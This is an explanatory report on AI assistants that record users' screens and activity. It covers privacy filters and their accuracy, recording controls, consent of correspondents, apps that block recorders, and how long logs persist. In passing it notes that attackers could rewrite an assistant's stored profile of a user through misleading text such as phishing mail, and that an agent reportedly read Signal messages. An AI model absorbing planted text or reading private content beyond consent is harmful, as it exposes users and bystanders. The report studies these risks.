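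Developers can usually make a filter miss fewer sensitive entries by letting it hide more harmless ones, or the reverse. A filter that hides every long number will miss few card numbers, but it will also hide order numbers and invoice totals.

### How good are current detectors?

The rates in that example are close to those OpenAI reports for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of artificial texts containing personal details. The model had a precision of 94.04% and a recall of 98.04%, which give an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 96%. OpenAI also reports an F1 of 97.43% after correcting errors in the dataset's labels. It noticed those errors while reviewing examples that its model had apparently got wrong. That kind of review can't find cases where the model's output and the label contain the same error.

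An independent test by Uppala (2026), reported in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, produced much lower scores. It ran the model on 32 datasets in 14 languages without further training. The table gives F1 scores on the English texts for Privacy Filter, Presidio, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, and GLiNER, an open model that detects whatever types of item the user specifies.

| Text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
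|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial personal details (AI4Privacy) | 86% | 43% | 58% | 54% |
| Artificial personal details (Nemotron) | 56% | 44% | 54% | 48% |
| Customer support | 60% | 43% | 35% | 42% |
| Financial documents | 55% | 39% | 50% | 58% |
| Medical consultations | 46% | 27% | 50% | 70% |
| Legal questions | 45% | 29% | 50% | 59% |

On the medical texts, Privacy Filter found 82% of the sensitive items, but only 32% of what it flagged was correct. With 200 sensitive items a day, it would miss about 36 and raise about 340 false alarms. A detection counted only if it began and ended at exactly the right character, so a filter that hid "Dr Khan" where the answer was "Khan" would score one miss and one false alarm, although it had protected the name. For a user, both error rates are therefore probably lower than these, but the scores don't show by how much.

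Privacy Filter detected email addresses and phone numbers best, with average F1 scores of 78% and 76%, and names worst, at 40%. When Uppala tested it on names in general text rather than private documents, it scored 40% in English, 4% in Persian and 3% in Ukrainian. The people it protects least therefore include many whose names were rare in its training data.

None of these datasets consists of activity logs, which may be harder to filter. File names and window titles are short, and OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter can hide too much or too little when it has little context. Training on similar text could help a lot. In Uppala's test, an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, overtook Privacy Filter on the AI4Privacy texts after training on only about 500 labelled examples. Doing the same for logs would require people to label realistic ones, and a maker's most realistic logs are those of its own customers.

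GPT-4o is from 2024, and its lead on medical and legal text suggests that current general-purpose models would do even better. But running one on every event would cost far more than running a small filter, and would usually mean sending the unfiltered events to a server.

### Tests of Recall's filter

By default, Recall does not save a snapshot when its filter detects something potentially sensitive. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, the filter runs on the PC and uses the same classification engine as Purview, the company's data-protection service for organisations. Microsoft's published list of what the filter looks for has more than 100 entries, almost all of them numbers or credentials, such as bank account, driving licence, tax and passport numbers, and access keys. The list does not include names, home addresses or illnesses.

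The journalist Avram Piltch has tested Recall's filter twice, each time putting sensitive information on the screen in different ways and checking what Recall had saved. He described the first test, in December 2024, in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. The second appeared in The Register in August 2025, and both Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* and PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* summarised it.

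| On the screen | Test | Did Recall save it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card details on the payment pages of two online shops | 2024 | No |
| A card number and a password in Notepad, next to "Capital One Visa" | 2024 | Yes |
| A loan application in PDF with a Social Security number and date of birth | 2024 | Yes |
| A web page he made himself, asking for a card number | 2024 | Yes |
| A Word document with the label "My SS#" | 2025 | No |
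| The same document with the label "Soc. #" | 2025 | Yes |
| A list of usernames and passwords without labels | 2025 | Yes |
| A bank's page showing the balance and deposits | 2025 | Yes |

The 2025 results are consistent with a filter that depends on keywords. PC Gamer reports that the filter usually worked when a word such as "password" or "pay" was visible. It also blocked most of the Social Security numbers and the bank account number itself.

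The Notepad failure in 2024 is harder to explain. Most of Piltch's data was invented, and a filter that uses the check digit would rightly ignore most invented card numbers, but he got the same results with a real card of his own. A valid number beside the word "Visa" seems to fit Microsoft's published rule, so either Recall applied a different rule or its software misread the text in the image.

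The filter saved the bank page because Microsoft's list includes account numbers but not balances or deposits. It worked as Microsoft designed it, so a more accurate version would still save the page.

Piltch showed that the filter fails on things people really do, such as keeping passwords in a text file, but one person's choice of cases can't show how often it fails in ordinary use. Microsoft replied to the first test by pointing to a blog post in which it promised to keep improving the filter and asked users to report what it missed. Its documentation is inconsistent about how much protection to expect. On one page, Microsoft states that Recall won't save snapshots when it detects sensitive information. The tests better match the description on its privacy page, which is only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers.

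Nobody appears to have published a new test of the filter in 2026. Hagenah's work that year dealt with extracting snapshots that Recall had already saved. Microsoft did add an option for employers, announced to administrators that April in *MC1269217* (2026). It lets an organisation use Purview to stop Recall from capturing content with a particular sensitivity label or type of information. The option is off by default. Microsoft lists labelled files, emails and Teams chats among the items the option covers. If an employer labelled all its personnel files, the option could keep a severance letter out of Recall even if the letter contained no card or identity number, because someone would already have judged it sensitive.

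### The memory that Atlas kept

OpenAI set a more ambitious rule for Atlas, a browser it has since retired. It said it designed the filters on browser memories to keep out identity numbers, bank accounts, online credentials, addresses and "private data like medical records and financial information". It blocked summaries entirely on some websites, such as adult sites.

Lena Cohen, a technologist at the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, tested these memories in October 2025, shortly after the browser's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025), she told the Washington Post that Atlas had memorised queries about getting reproductive health care through Planned Parenthood, along with a real doctor's name. Axios adds that prosecutors have used such searches in states that restrict abortion. OpenAI responded that it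 had improved its systems and that Atlas was not meant to remember details of a user's medical care.

The reply describes the memory as a mistake, but the written rule did not clearly forbid it. A search for a clinic is not a medical record, and a doctor's name is public information that many filters deliberately leave in. A filter could block every document from the clinic and still let through a sentence saying that the user had looked for its services.

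Axios and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield* both relied on the Post's report, so their articles describe the same test by one person. The test shows that the filters could fail on a very sensitive subject, but it doesn't show how often they did. The browser has been retired, so there is no way to check whether OpenAI's improvements worked. The result also can't be applied to Computer History, which records different data.

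### The severance log after filtering

The invented log with the severance offer contains no card number, password or identity number, so all six entries would pass a filter that followed Microsoft's list.

Privacy Filter's categories are broader. By its published definitions, it should recognise "R_Khan" as a private person's name and change the file name to something like `Severance_offer_PRIVATE_PERSON_v2.docx`. That is uncertain, because de Bourcy and colleagues say it may miss initials, uncommon names and text in mixed formats. The model hides URLs that identify a private person or lead to a page meant for a private audience, and the URL of the clinic's page about first visits does neither. Nothing in the search "severance pay if pregnant" fits any of the eight categories. The messaging app, the job site and the lunchtime gap would also remain.

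Masking Khan's name helps if the log belongs to the HR officer, because someone who copied the log would learn that an employee had received an offer but would not see the name. It helps very little if the log belongs to Khan, because the log is attached to Khan's own account.

These filters look for individual sensitive items, but an entry can also be sensitive because of what else is in the log. Software can recognise a password, which is dangerous wherever it appears, without knowing anything else about the user. The word "pregnant", however, is harmless in a biology student's notes but revealing next to a severance offer. A maker could add a list of medical words to the filter, but it would then hide the student's notes and still miss a search for folic acid, a supplement that doctors recommend in early pregnancy. Replacing each hidden word with the label "health" would also reveal its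 subject. Privacy Filter can avoid this by using one neutral label for everything it hides, but this gives the assistant less information to work with.

### A model that judges the setting

Another approach is to ask a language model whether a piece of information belongs in the log. Shaikh and colleagues built a system that watched people's computer use and wrote statements about those people. It includes a similar check, called Audit, based on Nissenbaum's account of privacy as a fit between information and setting. The system can draw conclusions from a new observation only if the observation passes this check.

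1. The system searches the statements it has already written about the user for any that relate to the new observation.
2. A language model reads both and answers five questions. Is the user disclosing something new? What type of data is it? Whom is it mainly about? Who would receive it? Should the system receive it?
3. If the last answer is no, the system discards the observation.

In the researchers' example, a professor types a banking password. The system blocks the observation because it has no record of him sharing a password with anyone, and it has a statement that he "only discusses financial matters with his spouse". It would allow a work email about a conference, because he often sends those.

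The researchers tested this step with the 18 people who had let the system read their last 200 emails. Participants flagged seven of 180 statements (3.9%) as violating their privacy preferences. The researchers found no card numbers, phone numbers or addresses copied word for word into the statements. The full system and two simplified versions each described how participants share information, and 11 of the 18 participants preferred the full system's description.

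The seven failures had different causes. One participant flagged two statements and was surprised that the system had named friends who appeared in messages. Another flagged three and complained about one that came from the phishing email mentioned earlier. The researchers warn that advertisers and attackers could rewrite such a profile by sending the user misleading text.

The 3.9% is the share of objectionable statements among those the system kept, so it isn't comparable with a filter's miss rate. The study doesn't report how many sensitive observations the audit blocked or how many harmless ones it discarded. The simplified versions lacked other parts of the system besides the audit, so comparing them with the full system can't show how many statements participants would have flagged without the audit. Most participants came from one academic institution, and the test used emails, whereas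 an always-on assistant would mostly see screens.

In the severance log, the audit might well block the search about pregnancy pay if the user had never discussed health on the computer, but it might let the search through if the user often did. The outcome is more troubling for Khan, who is a bystander. The answer to the third question would identify Khan as the person the data is about, but the final decision depends on what the system has learned about the user's preferences. An HR officer who handles such cases every day would have taught it that they are normal.

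The audit also requires a good deal of information about the people it is meant to protect. The statement about the professor and his spouse is itself private, and the system had to store it to determine that it should ignore a password.

Later systems use the same idea in different ways. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), a study of inferring people's goals from their computer use, the model has to assign each observation to a type such as health information, work activity or browsing activity, although a search like "severance pay if pregnant" fits all three. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, instead checks information just before it is shared. Its instructions tell the agent to remove any detail that the request does not require, that does not suit the recipient, or that comes from a private file the user did not name. This check can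 account for the recipient, whom a recorder can't know in advance, but it leaves the log complete and so doesn't protect against someone who steals the log.

### What filtering costs

A filter has to read whatever it hides. Recall's filter does this on the PC, but Atlas normally summarised pages on OpenAI's servers, so those servers received even the pages whose details the filters were supposed to keep out of the memories. Makers can already avoid this by filtering on the device. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters, uses 50 million of them at a time, and can run on a laptop or in a web browser. Shaikh and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to judge privacy and ran it on their own servers, but they hope that later versions will fit on people's devices.

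Filtering also removes information that the assistant needs. OpenAI's demonstration of Privacy Filter uses an email confirming a product's launch date and project file number. The filter masks both, along with the names and contact details. The assistant could not later tell a user when the launch was, although the date is hardly private. If the filter masked Khan's name in the severance log, the assistant could not search the log for "the letter for Khan."

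Replacing the name Khan with the same code everywhere, such as "Person 1", would let the assistant connect the letter with a later email about it. But anyone else who read the log could make the same connection, as with the numbers in the AOL file.

Blocking whole snapshots makes each false alarm more harmful. If the filter mistakes a long order number for a bank account number, Recall loses everything else on the screen, including the document the user may want to find again. Users notice when a search fails, but they seldom look through months of snapshots for a card number that should not be there. A company that adjusts its filter in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it block less.

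## What can users and other people refuse?

Users of an always-on assistant can refuse recording altogether, pause it, or exclude particular apps and sites. People who write to those users can refuse very little, because the makers ask only the user for permission. Some developers of messaging apps and browsers have therefore begun to block recorders.

An opt-in feature records nothing until the user turns it on, while an opt-out feature records until the user turns it off. Pausing stops the recording for a time, and scoping limits it to certain applications and sites. A user opts in once, with the settings open and time to read them, but has to remember to pause each time something private comes up, usually while thinking about that matter and not about the recorder.

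### How the makers ask

Microsoft first planned to have Recall on by default, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT запам'ятає вашу роботу на Mac* (2026), so anyone who clicked quickly through the setup of a new PC would have had it running. After criticism in May 2024, Microsoft promised on 7 June that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. The redesign it described that September also let people remove Recall from Windows.

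Users can decline OpenAI's Computer History at several points before it starts. The feature requires Memories, the setting that lets ChatGPT carry context from one chat to the next, and company accounts also need an administrator's approval. According to Kaspersky, the user then reads a set of warnings, chooses which applications and sites to record, and confirms several macOS permission prompts.

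The macOS Accessibility permission lets the ChatGPT app read the windows of other applications, including any that the user has excluded in ChatGPT. OpenAI's software applies the user's list, and macOS doesn't enforce it, so a user who excludes Messages is relying on OpenAI to respect that choice.

### Include lists and exclude lists

Computer History can record only the applications and sites on an include list, or everything except those on an exclude list. OpenAI says the feature draws on "the apps and websites you choose to include", which sounds like an include list. But MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, reports that the exclude list is the default.

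Other accounts are consistent with MindStudio's. The MacStories reviewer began by excluding three applications that store passwords, and did not mention choosing what to include. Kaspersky advises readers to add their private messaging and finance apps to the exclusion list, which would be unnecessary if the software excluded those apps by default.

The reviewer's list also shows how an exclude list fails. The list covered Passwords, 1Password and Keychain Access, which hold the kind of secret most people would think of first. It omitted Messages, and a colleague's full name was in the log by the time the review appeared. The reviewer expected to add to the list after seeing what the feature collected, but by then the feature would already have recorded the data.

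MindStudio adds that OpenAI recommends excluding health and finance apps. If the owner of the invented log with the severance offer had excluded a banking app and a health app, all six entries would still be there. The offer was a Word document, the question about pregnancy went to a search engine, and the clinic's site may have been new to the user that morning. People can list the sensitive applications and sites they already use, but an illness or a divorce brings new ones. Excluding the whole browser would solve this, but the assistant would then miss most of what it is supposed to find.

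With an include list of Word, Excel and the employer's website, the same log would hold the severance file but nothing about the clinic, the search or the job site. Mistakes are also easier to correct with an include list, because the user finds out about a missing application when the assistant fails to answer a question, whereas an application missing from an exclude list keeps being recorded while the assistant works well. Neither list can keep the severance letter out of the log without also leaving out the user's ordinary work in Word.

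Makers have an understandable reason to prefer the exclude list, because a new subscriber who included only two apps would find that the assistant had little information to work with, and might give up on it. OpenAI could keep the default and still reduce the risk by excluding well-known health, finance and messaging apps in advance and letting users remove them from the list. It could also ask users before recording each newly installed app. Kaspersky suggests checking at least twice a week which apps and sites the feature has recorded, but by the time users find one they forgot to exclude, OpenAI's servers have probably summarised its events.

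### Private windows and password fields

Computer History skips private windows and masked password fields without needing an exclusion list. It relies on the browser to label the window as private and on the application to label the field as secret. A password in a note has no such label, and a password field may lose its label when the user chooses to display the password.

Users also have to think of private browsing in advance. The user in the invented log would have had to open a private window before typing "severance pay if pregnant". Many people know private browsing as a way to keep a search out of the history on a shared computer, and may not think of using it to keep a search from an assistant. It also covers only the browser, so if the clinic confirms an appointment by email, the confirmation appears in the mail program, which Computer History records unless the user has excluded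 it.

### Do people understand and use these controls?

There is little direct evidence about always-on assistants, but researchers have studied the activity logs that Google keeps for its account holders. For *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021), Farke and colleagues surveyed 153 people about My Activity, the page where Google shows people their stored searches, videos and other activity. Alashwali summarises some of the results in *Users' Activity Logs* (2026). Only 12% of participants described themselves as "extremely aware" of the page, and 36% had visited it. More than a third were surprised by how much Google had collected.

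Participants who looked at their own activity on the page tended to become less concerned about the collection and to see more benefit in it, and only a quarter said they would change a setting or their behaviour. A page that displays the log may therefore increase trust in the company more than it protects the user's privacy. Computer History has a similar page, a timeline of summaries. However, when Radway and colleagues showed people what a language model had inferred from their phones, participants said they would share less. A timeline of events may reassure people because it leaves out what someone could infer from those events. Both studies asked people what they would do, which is weaker evidence than observing what they did.

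Alashwali's study reanalyses interviews held in August 2021 with 30 Google account holders in Saudi Arabia. The interviewer had them log in and look at their activity. Some valued the log because it let them find a page they had closed by mistake, which is much the same reason OpenAI gives for Computer History. Others did not know about Google's practices or its controls.

Some participants confused the browsing history on their own device with the log on Google's servers. Computer History could cause the same confusion, because its memory files are stored on the Mac but written by a model on OpenAI's servers. Participants also confused security measures with privacy measures. Someone who does this might think a strong password protects them from the company that holds the log.

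A sample of thirty people recruited through a university mailing list and social media can reveal kinds of misunderstanding but not how common each one is. The logs also differ, because in 2021 Google turned on its record of web and app activity by default, whereas everyone who uses Computer History has at least seen a warning and chosen to proceed. Computer History users probably know that a recorder exists, but it is less certain that they know what it covers, particularly if they believe they chose what to include.

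Research on other products has had similar results. In a study by Ul Haque and colleagues that Alashwali cites, most participants had not changed Google's activity settings. Users aren't solely to blame. In 2022, Google agreed to pay $392 million in the US to settle claims that it had misled people about its location settings.

### The other side of the conversation

When one person in a conversation runs an always-on assistant, it records both people's messages, although only that person agreed to it. If Khan emails the HR officer to say that she is pregnant, the officer's Mac can record the text on the screen, and a server can turn it into a summary that includes Khan's name. Kaspersky points out that correspondents don't know this copy exists. Disappearing messages don't protect them unless the messaging app also marks its window as private.

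OpenAI leaves it to users to get consent from the people they communicate with. It tells users to pause collection for communications "unless the people involved have agreed", and gave much the same instruction for Chronicle. According to MacStories, anyone turning on Computer History agrees to pause it during audio and video calls, which takes one click in the menu bar. The reviewer welcomed the reminder but doubted that many people would comply, because people already ignore similar warnings from software that summarises meetings.

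Pausing the recorder is easier for calls, which have a beginning and an end, than for messages, which arrive all day. The recorder may capture a message before the user has seen who sent it. A user who followed the instruction strictly would have to pause recording before opening any conversation with someone who had not agreed to be recorded, then remember to resume it afterwards.

Pausing also removes some of what makes the product useful. Kaspersky gives an example of a request the feature is meant to handle, sending a reminder to "whoever I was emailing about last week's deliveries". The assistant can identify that person only if it recorded the emails. Unless everyone concerned has consented, a user who follows OpenAI's instruction can't get this kind of help.

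Getting consent is realistic within a small team that talks every day, but much harder with a stranger who writes first or with someone who depends on the user and may not feel free to object. Kaspersky recommends that doctors, lawyers and others with a duty of confidentiality limit the feature or turn it off, which protects their patients and clients without asking them to do anything. There is some evidence that people care about bystanders when they think of them. Alashwali reports that only 28.3% of the smart-speaker owners studied by Malkin and colleagues had privacy concerns about their speakers, but that concern was greater when recordings contained the voices of guests or children.

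Someone who worries about being recorded when they write to another person can ask that person about it, call instead, or leave out the sensitive part. People who are only named in a message or document don't have even these options.

### Applications that block the recorder

The encrypted messaging app Signal protects messages while they travel between devices, but not on the screen, where they must be readable. In May 2025 Signal began blocking Recall by default on Windows 11 with a setting called Screen security. The setting uses the same Windows mechanism that stops people from taking screenshots of films, so any screenshot of the Signal window comes out blank, including the user's own.

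Two months later, the browser company Brave found a way to block Recall without blocking ordinary screenshots. Microsoft had said that Recall would not save private browsing windows, and had given browsers a way to identify them. Brave began marking all its windows as private, so Recall did not save them. Signal could not do the same because Microsoft offered that exemption only to browsers.

On 20 November 2026 Signal extended its block to the assistants built into phones. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026), the foundation's president, names Siri AI's Onscreen Awareness and Google's Gemini Intelligence as the reason, arguing that they capture messages from the screen and pass them to databases or servers beyond Signal's control. Starks (2026), in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*, adds that the announcement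 followed reports that Meta's agent Muse had read Signal messages. Even an assistant that reads the screen only on request can expose a correspondent's message this way.

On an iPhone with iOS 27, Signal blocks all screenshots of its chats by default. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomes this default for the setting, which is called Block Siri AI. The Android version turns on the block only when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, and then shows a prompt for turning it off. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) attributes this difference to Signal's inability to detect screenshot attempts on many Android phones, where a permanent block would make screenshots fail without explanation. If a user turns the block off, the prompt does not return for 90 days.

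Signal's block is the only one of these controls that can protect a correspondent without the other person having to think about it, but it works only if that person leaves it on. In a group conversation, one member without the block is enough to expose the messages. If each of ten members independently has a 90% chance of using a device on which the block works, the chance that all ten are protected is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Anyone who reads the group on a Mac removes the protection, because Signal has no block there.

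Another reason Whittaker calls screenshot blocking an incomplete remedy is that an assistant might read messages from files on the device instead of from the screen. Blocking also inconveniences people who have nothing to do with AI, since someone who wants to screenshot a threatening message as evidence must first find the setting and turn it off.

### The cost to screen-reader users

Signal acknowledged in 2025 that its Windows block could interfere with accessibility software such as screen readers and magnifiers. It let users turn the block off, but doing so removes their protection from Recall. People with poor sight may therefore have to choose between reading their messages comfortably and keeping them out of Recall's log.

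Blocking screenshots would not stop a recorder such as Computer History, which reads text through the accessibility interface. Signal could keep its messages from the recorder by withholding that text, but then a blind user's screen reader could not read them aloud. Whittaker complains that agents now use accessibility settings, which exist to help people use their devices, as a "skeleton key".

An operating system can reduce the conflict by distinguishing between the two kinds of program. Since Android 14, released in 2023, developers have been able to mark part of a screen as sensitive, so that only services declared as accessibility tools can read it. This depends on Google keeping other software from falsely declaring itself an accessibility tool. A similar rule on the Mac would let Signal make its content readable to a screen reader but not to an assistant, even if the user had given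 both permission to use the accessibility interface.

### What Apple, Google and Microsoft offer

Apple lets users exclude individual applications from Siri AI. When Siri AI first appeared, users had to change several settings to keep it out of an application, and neither they nor developers could block its on-screen awareness. In October 2026, Apple added a list called Excluded Apps in iOS 27.2. Siri AI can't read an application on the list or answer questions about what that application shows on the screen. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, counts the change as a success for a campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

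*iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026) reports that excluding a messaging app also stops Siri from reading its messages aloud or sending replies. Klosowski takes this loss as evidence that the setting works. The loss matters more to people who find it hard to read or type. The same update gave Siri AI access to more material, including voicemail, Safari's browsing history and photos attached to messages. People who had accepted the earlier version therefore had to recheck their settings to keep the same limits.

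The Mac has the same list, and Signal recommends that Mac users add its app to it. The list covers Siri, search and suggestions but not ChatGPT, so anyone who uses both assistants on a Mac has to exclude Signal in two places.

Google lets people choose which applications Gemini can connect to, but Signal is not among them because it does not support the connection. As of 29 November 2026, users could not turn off Gemini's screen context, which reads the screen automatically, for individual applications, only for all of them at once. Basic functions such as timers require a setting that also lets Gemini read notifications, which may contain a message's text.

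On Windows, users can tell Recall to leave out specific applications and websites, and developers can use the two methods that Brave and Signal adopted. On the Mac, Signal has found no reliable way to block screenshots, because macOS protects a window only against continuous recording, and most agents take single screenshots.

Signal wants all three companies to let developers opt their applications out of AI access, including to the screen, files and notifications, without breaking other functions. It also wants them to document how their assistants read data, because its engineers have spent months trying to find out. None of the three responded immediately to Starks. Microsoft and Google later declined to comment to The Record, a security news site. Whittaker is still "cautiously optimistic", because Google and Apple are discussing the matter with Signal.

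A reasonable objection to giving developers the final say is that a bank could shut out every assistant except its own, and a disabled customer who relied on an outside one would lose access to the account. Signal avoids this by letting the user turn off its block. But a user who turns it off also exposes the other people in the conversation, and Signal's announcement describes no way for them to find out.

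## How long is the record kept, and does deletion remove it?

OpenAI's recorders delete the raw activity within hours or days but keep the summaries until the user deletes them. Computer History, for example, stores events for up to 48 hours, but the Mac still holds last week's memory files, which give times, file names and people's names in plain prose.

The table shows how long each layer lasts under the makers' terms at the dates given.

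| Product and date of terms | Raw record | Copy on the company's servers | Summary | Copy in a later chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer History, August 2026 | Up to 48 hours on the Mac | Not kept after processing | Until the user deletes it | As long as the chat |
| Chronicle, May 2026 | Six hours on the Mac | Not kept after processing | Until the user deletes it | As long as the chat |
| Atlas, July 2026 | Page contents, until summarised | Filtered summaries, up to seven days | Browser memories, with no stated expiry | As long as the chat |
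| Recall, 2025 | Snapshots, for 30 to 180 days or until their disk space is full | None | None | None |

9to5Mac and IT Brief both took the retention periods they reported for Computer History from OpenAI's documentation. Kaspersky adds that the app deletes raw events once it has summarised them, which means many probably last much less than 48 hours. Chronicle's six-hour limit applied only while the program was running, a condition that The Next Web left out. If someone quit the program after an hour, the captures may have stayed in the Mac's temporary folder for longer than six hours.

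*Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline* (2026), a blog post for programmers, lists the memory files' lack of an expiry date as one of the product's limitations and suggests deleting irrelevant memories every week. At the rate estimated earlier from the file MacStories printed, a working week produces about 240 files and 150,000 words, so few people will sort through them thoroughly. Chronicle and Computer History use different folders, so someone who tried Chronicle in the spring of 2026 may still have its memory files even though OpenAI has replaced it.

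The 48-hour limit is still useful. According to the blog post, the raw events can include passwords and access keys typed into an ordinary window. A summary is much less likely to repeat those word for word. Deleting the events removes the exact text but leaves the summary of what the user was doing.

Recall writes no summaries, so its lasting record consists of the snapshots. Users and administrators can set Windows to delete them after 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. If nobody sets a period, Windows deletes the oldest snapshots only when Recall has filled its share of the disk. Microsoft said in 2024 that the default share on a PC with 256 GB of storage was 25 GB, enough for about three months. The default on a PC with 1 TB is 150 GB, which would hold about a year and a half of snapshots at the same rate. A larger disk can therefore make the record much longer without the user choosing that.

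Screenshots taken one at a time can be kept longer than those captured continuously. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, a screenshot taken within a chat follows the same rules as any other uploaded file, which OpenAI stores in the cloud. Chronicle collected far more images but kept each one for only hours.

### Following one deleted entry

Suppose the invented log with the severance offer belongs to the HR officer. At noon she asks ChatGPT to summarise her morning, and the answer mentions Khan's offer and pregnancy. Two weeks later she deletes the morning's entry from the Computer History timeline. That removes the memory file from her Mac, but its content may remain in several other places.

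- The noon chat still contains the answer, and OpenAI stores it until she deletes that too. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* makes deletion subject to "standard retention and legal obligations".
- ChatGPT may have made its own note about Khan. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats among the sources for that feature, so it could also make one later from the chat she forgot.
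- The memory file for the next ten minutes may mention the same letter.
- If she asked the assistant to automate her severance letters, the resulting skill could include a folder name or a client's name. The blog post explains that Codex builds such skills from recorded activity and that programmers can package them for other people to install.
- A backup may hold the deleted file. Apple's Time Machine keeps daily copies for the past month and weekly copies from before that until the backup disk is full. It could also have copied the raw events during their short life, unless OpenAI told macOS to skip them.
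- If her settings allowed training on chats, a model may have learned from the noon conversation. Deleting the chat can keep it out of later training, but it does not change a model that OpenAI has already trained.

She would have to remember the noon chat to delete it, and its title might be something like "Morning summary". Atlas had a similar problem. According to OpenAI, deleting all chats didn't delete the browser memories, and users had to delete their web history to remove those.

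Disconnecting a source doesn't delete data the assistant has already retrieved from it. If a user disconnects Gmail from Codex, Codex can no longer fetch new messages, but earlier chats that used Gmail data remain until the user deletes them.

Computer History's bulk-deletion buttons clear either everything or, at most, the last day. That is enough for someone who has just opened a clinic's website with the recorder on, but someone who wants to keep the last month and remove everything older has to delete the entries or files individually. Recall, by contrast, lets users delete a chosen period, everything from one application or website, or the results of a search.

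Employees may not be allowed to delete anything from a company account. In June 2026, Google announced in *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* that administrators could decide whether staff may delete their Gemini chats. An employer may have good reasons to keep business records, but if it blocks deletion, an employee who accidentally shared something private with Gemini would have to ask the employer to remove it.

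### "Unless required by law"

OpenAI promises not to store Chronicle's screenshots after processing them "unless required by law". Kaspersky reports a similar exception for Computer History. A 2025 court order shows that such exceptions can be broad.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their chats, which would destroy evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

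It covered people using the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including temporary chats, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI stores no logs. So people with paid personal subscriptions could not rely on deletion, although large organisations still could.

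OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld it in June. On 9 October Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved under the order and continue preserving chats from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. It said that it held the saved data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still have been stored when the order ended.

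In a separate dispute, the publishers asked for a random sample of 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand them over with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. OpenAI had kept these chats in the ordinary way, so the order affected users who had never deleted anything. Removing names gives those users limited protection, as the AOL release showed.

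The preservation order ended before OpenAI released Chronicle, so it never applied to an activity log. A similar order today might, because a model on OpenAI's servers generates the memory files. If a court ordered OpenAI to preserve all output, the company might have to keep copies of the summaries it now discards.

Users can also have a duty to preserve their own logs. If Khan sued her employer over the severance offer in an American court, the HR officer's log could be relevant evidence. The employer would then have to stop any automatic deletion of it, and the officer could get into trouble for clearing her history.

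### Google's change to Gemini

Companies can also lengthen a retention period. Gemini stores chats rather than a continuous log, but when people use it as their phone's assistant, those chats can include screen content and web page addresses. The 26 October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gave a 72-hour retention period for chats held while the user had turned off the setting that saves them. Google said it needed the chats to respond to the user, protect people and recover from a possible system failure.

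On 16 November Google changed the page to say that with history off, "future chats will still be saved for around 2 months" (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*). That is about 20 times the previous three days, and roughly twice the 30 days for which OpenAI and Anthropic keep temporary chats. Google declined to explain the increase to Dellinger and pointed to a blog post about making Gemini safer. Detecting misuse is a plausible reason for keeping chats longer than three days, because a pattern may take weeks to appear, but the blog post does not explain why Google needs two months.

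*Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reports that an update, due to reach users worldwide over the following weeks, lets people keep their history while refusing to let Google train models on it. This helps people who previously had to give up their history to avoid training. The update is worse for people who had turned history off so that Google would hold as little as possible, although their chats are still kept for much less than the default 18 months.

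Google keeps Gemini chats even longer, for up to three years, if human reviewers have read them. It disconnects these chats from the user's account, but keeps them even if the user deletes the originals. Users who have turned history off still give Google the last 24 hours of their chats when they send feedback about an answer, and Google may keep those for up to three years too.

### How much one theft exposes

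A thief who copies a log once gets everything the assistant has not yet deleted. The table assumes 48 memory files and 30,000 words per eight-hour day, as estimated earlier, and 250 working days a year. It also assumes the user does something especially sensitive, such as looking up a symptom or a divorce lawyer, on four random days a year.

| Retention period | Memory files exposed | Words exposed | Chance that at least one sensitive day is included |
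|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 96 | 60,000 | 2% |
| 30 days (21 working days) | 1,008 | 630,000 | 29% |
| 1 year | 12,000 | 7.5 million | 100% |

The number of words grows in proportion to the retention period, but for most people the last column matters more. A thief who gets two days of someone's log will probably find only ordinary work, but a year of it will include all four sensitive days. If the log never expires, the exposure keeps growing for as long as the person uses the assistant.

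Short retention helps less if the malware stays on the computer, because it can copy each new file before the assistant deletes it. If the malware goes unnoticed for two weeks, a two-day limit exposes 16 days of activity and a one-year limit exposes 379. The shorter limit still protects most of the activity from before the infection, but the one-year limit now exposes about 24 times as much as the two-day limit, compared with about 180 times if the malware had copied the record only once, on arrival.

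### Finding last month's file

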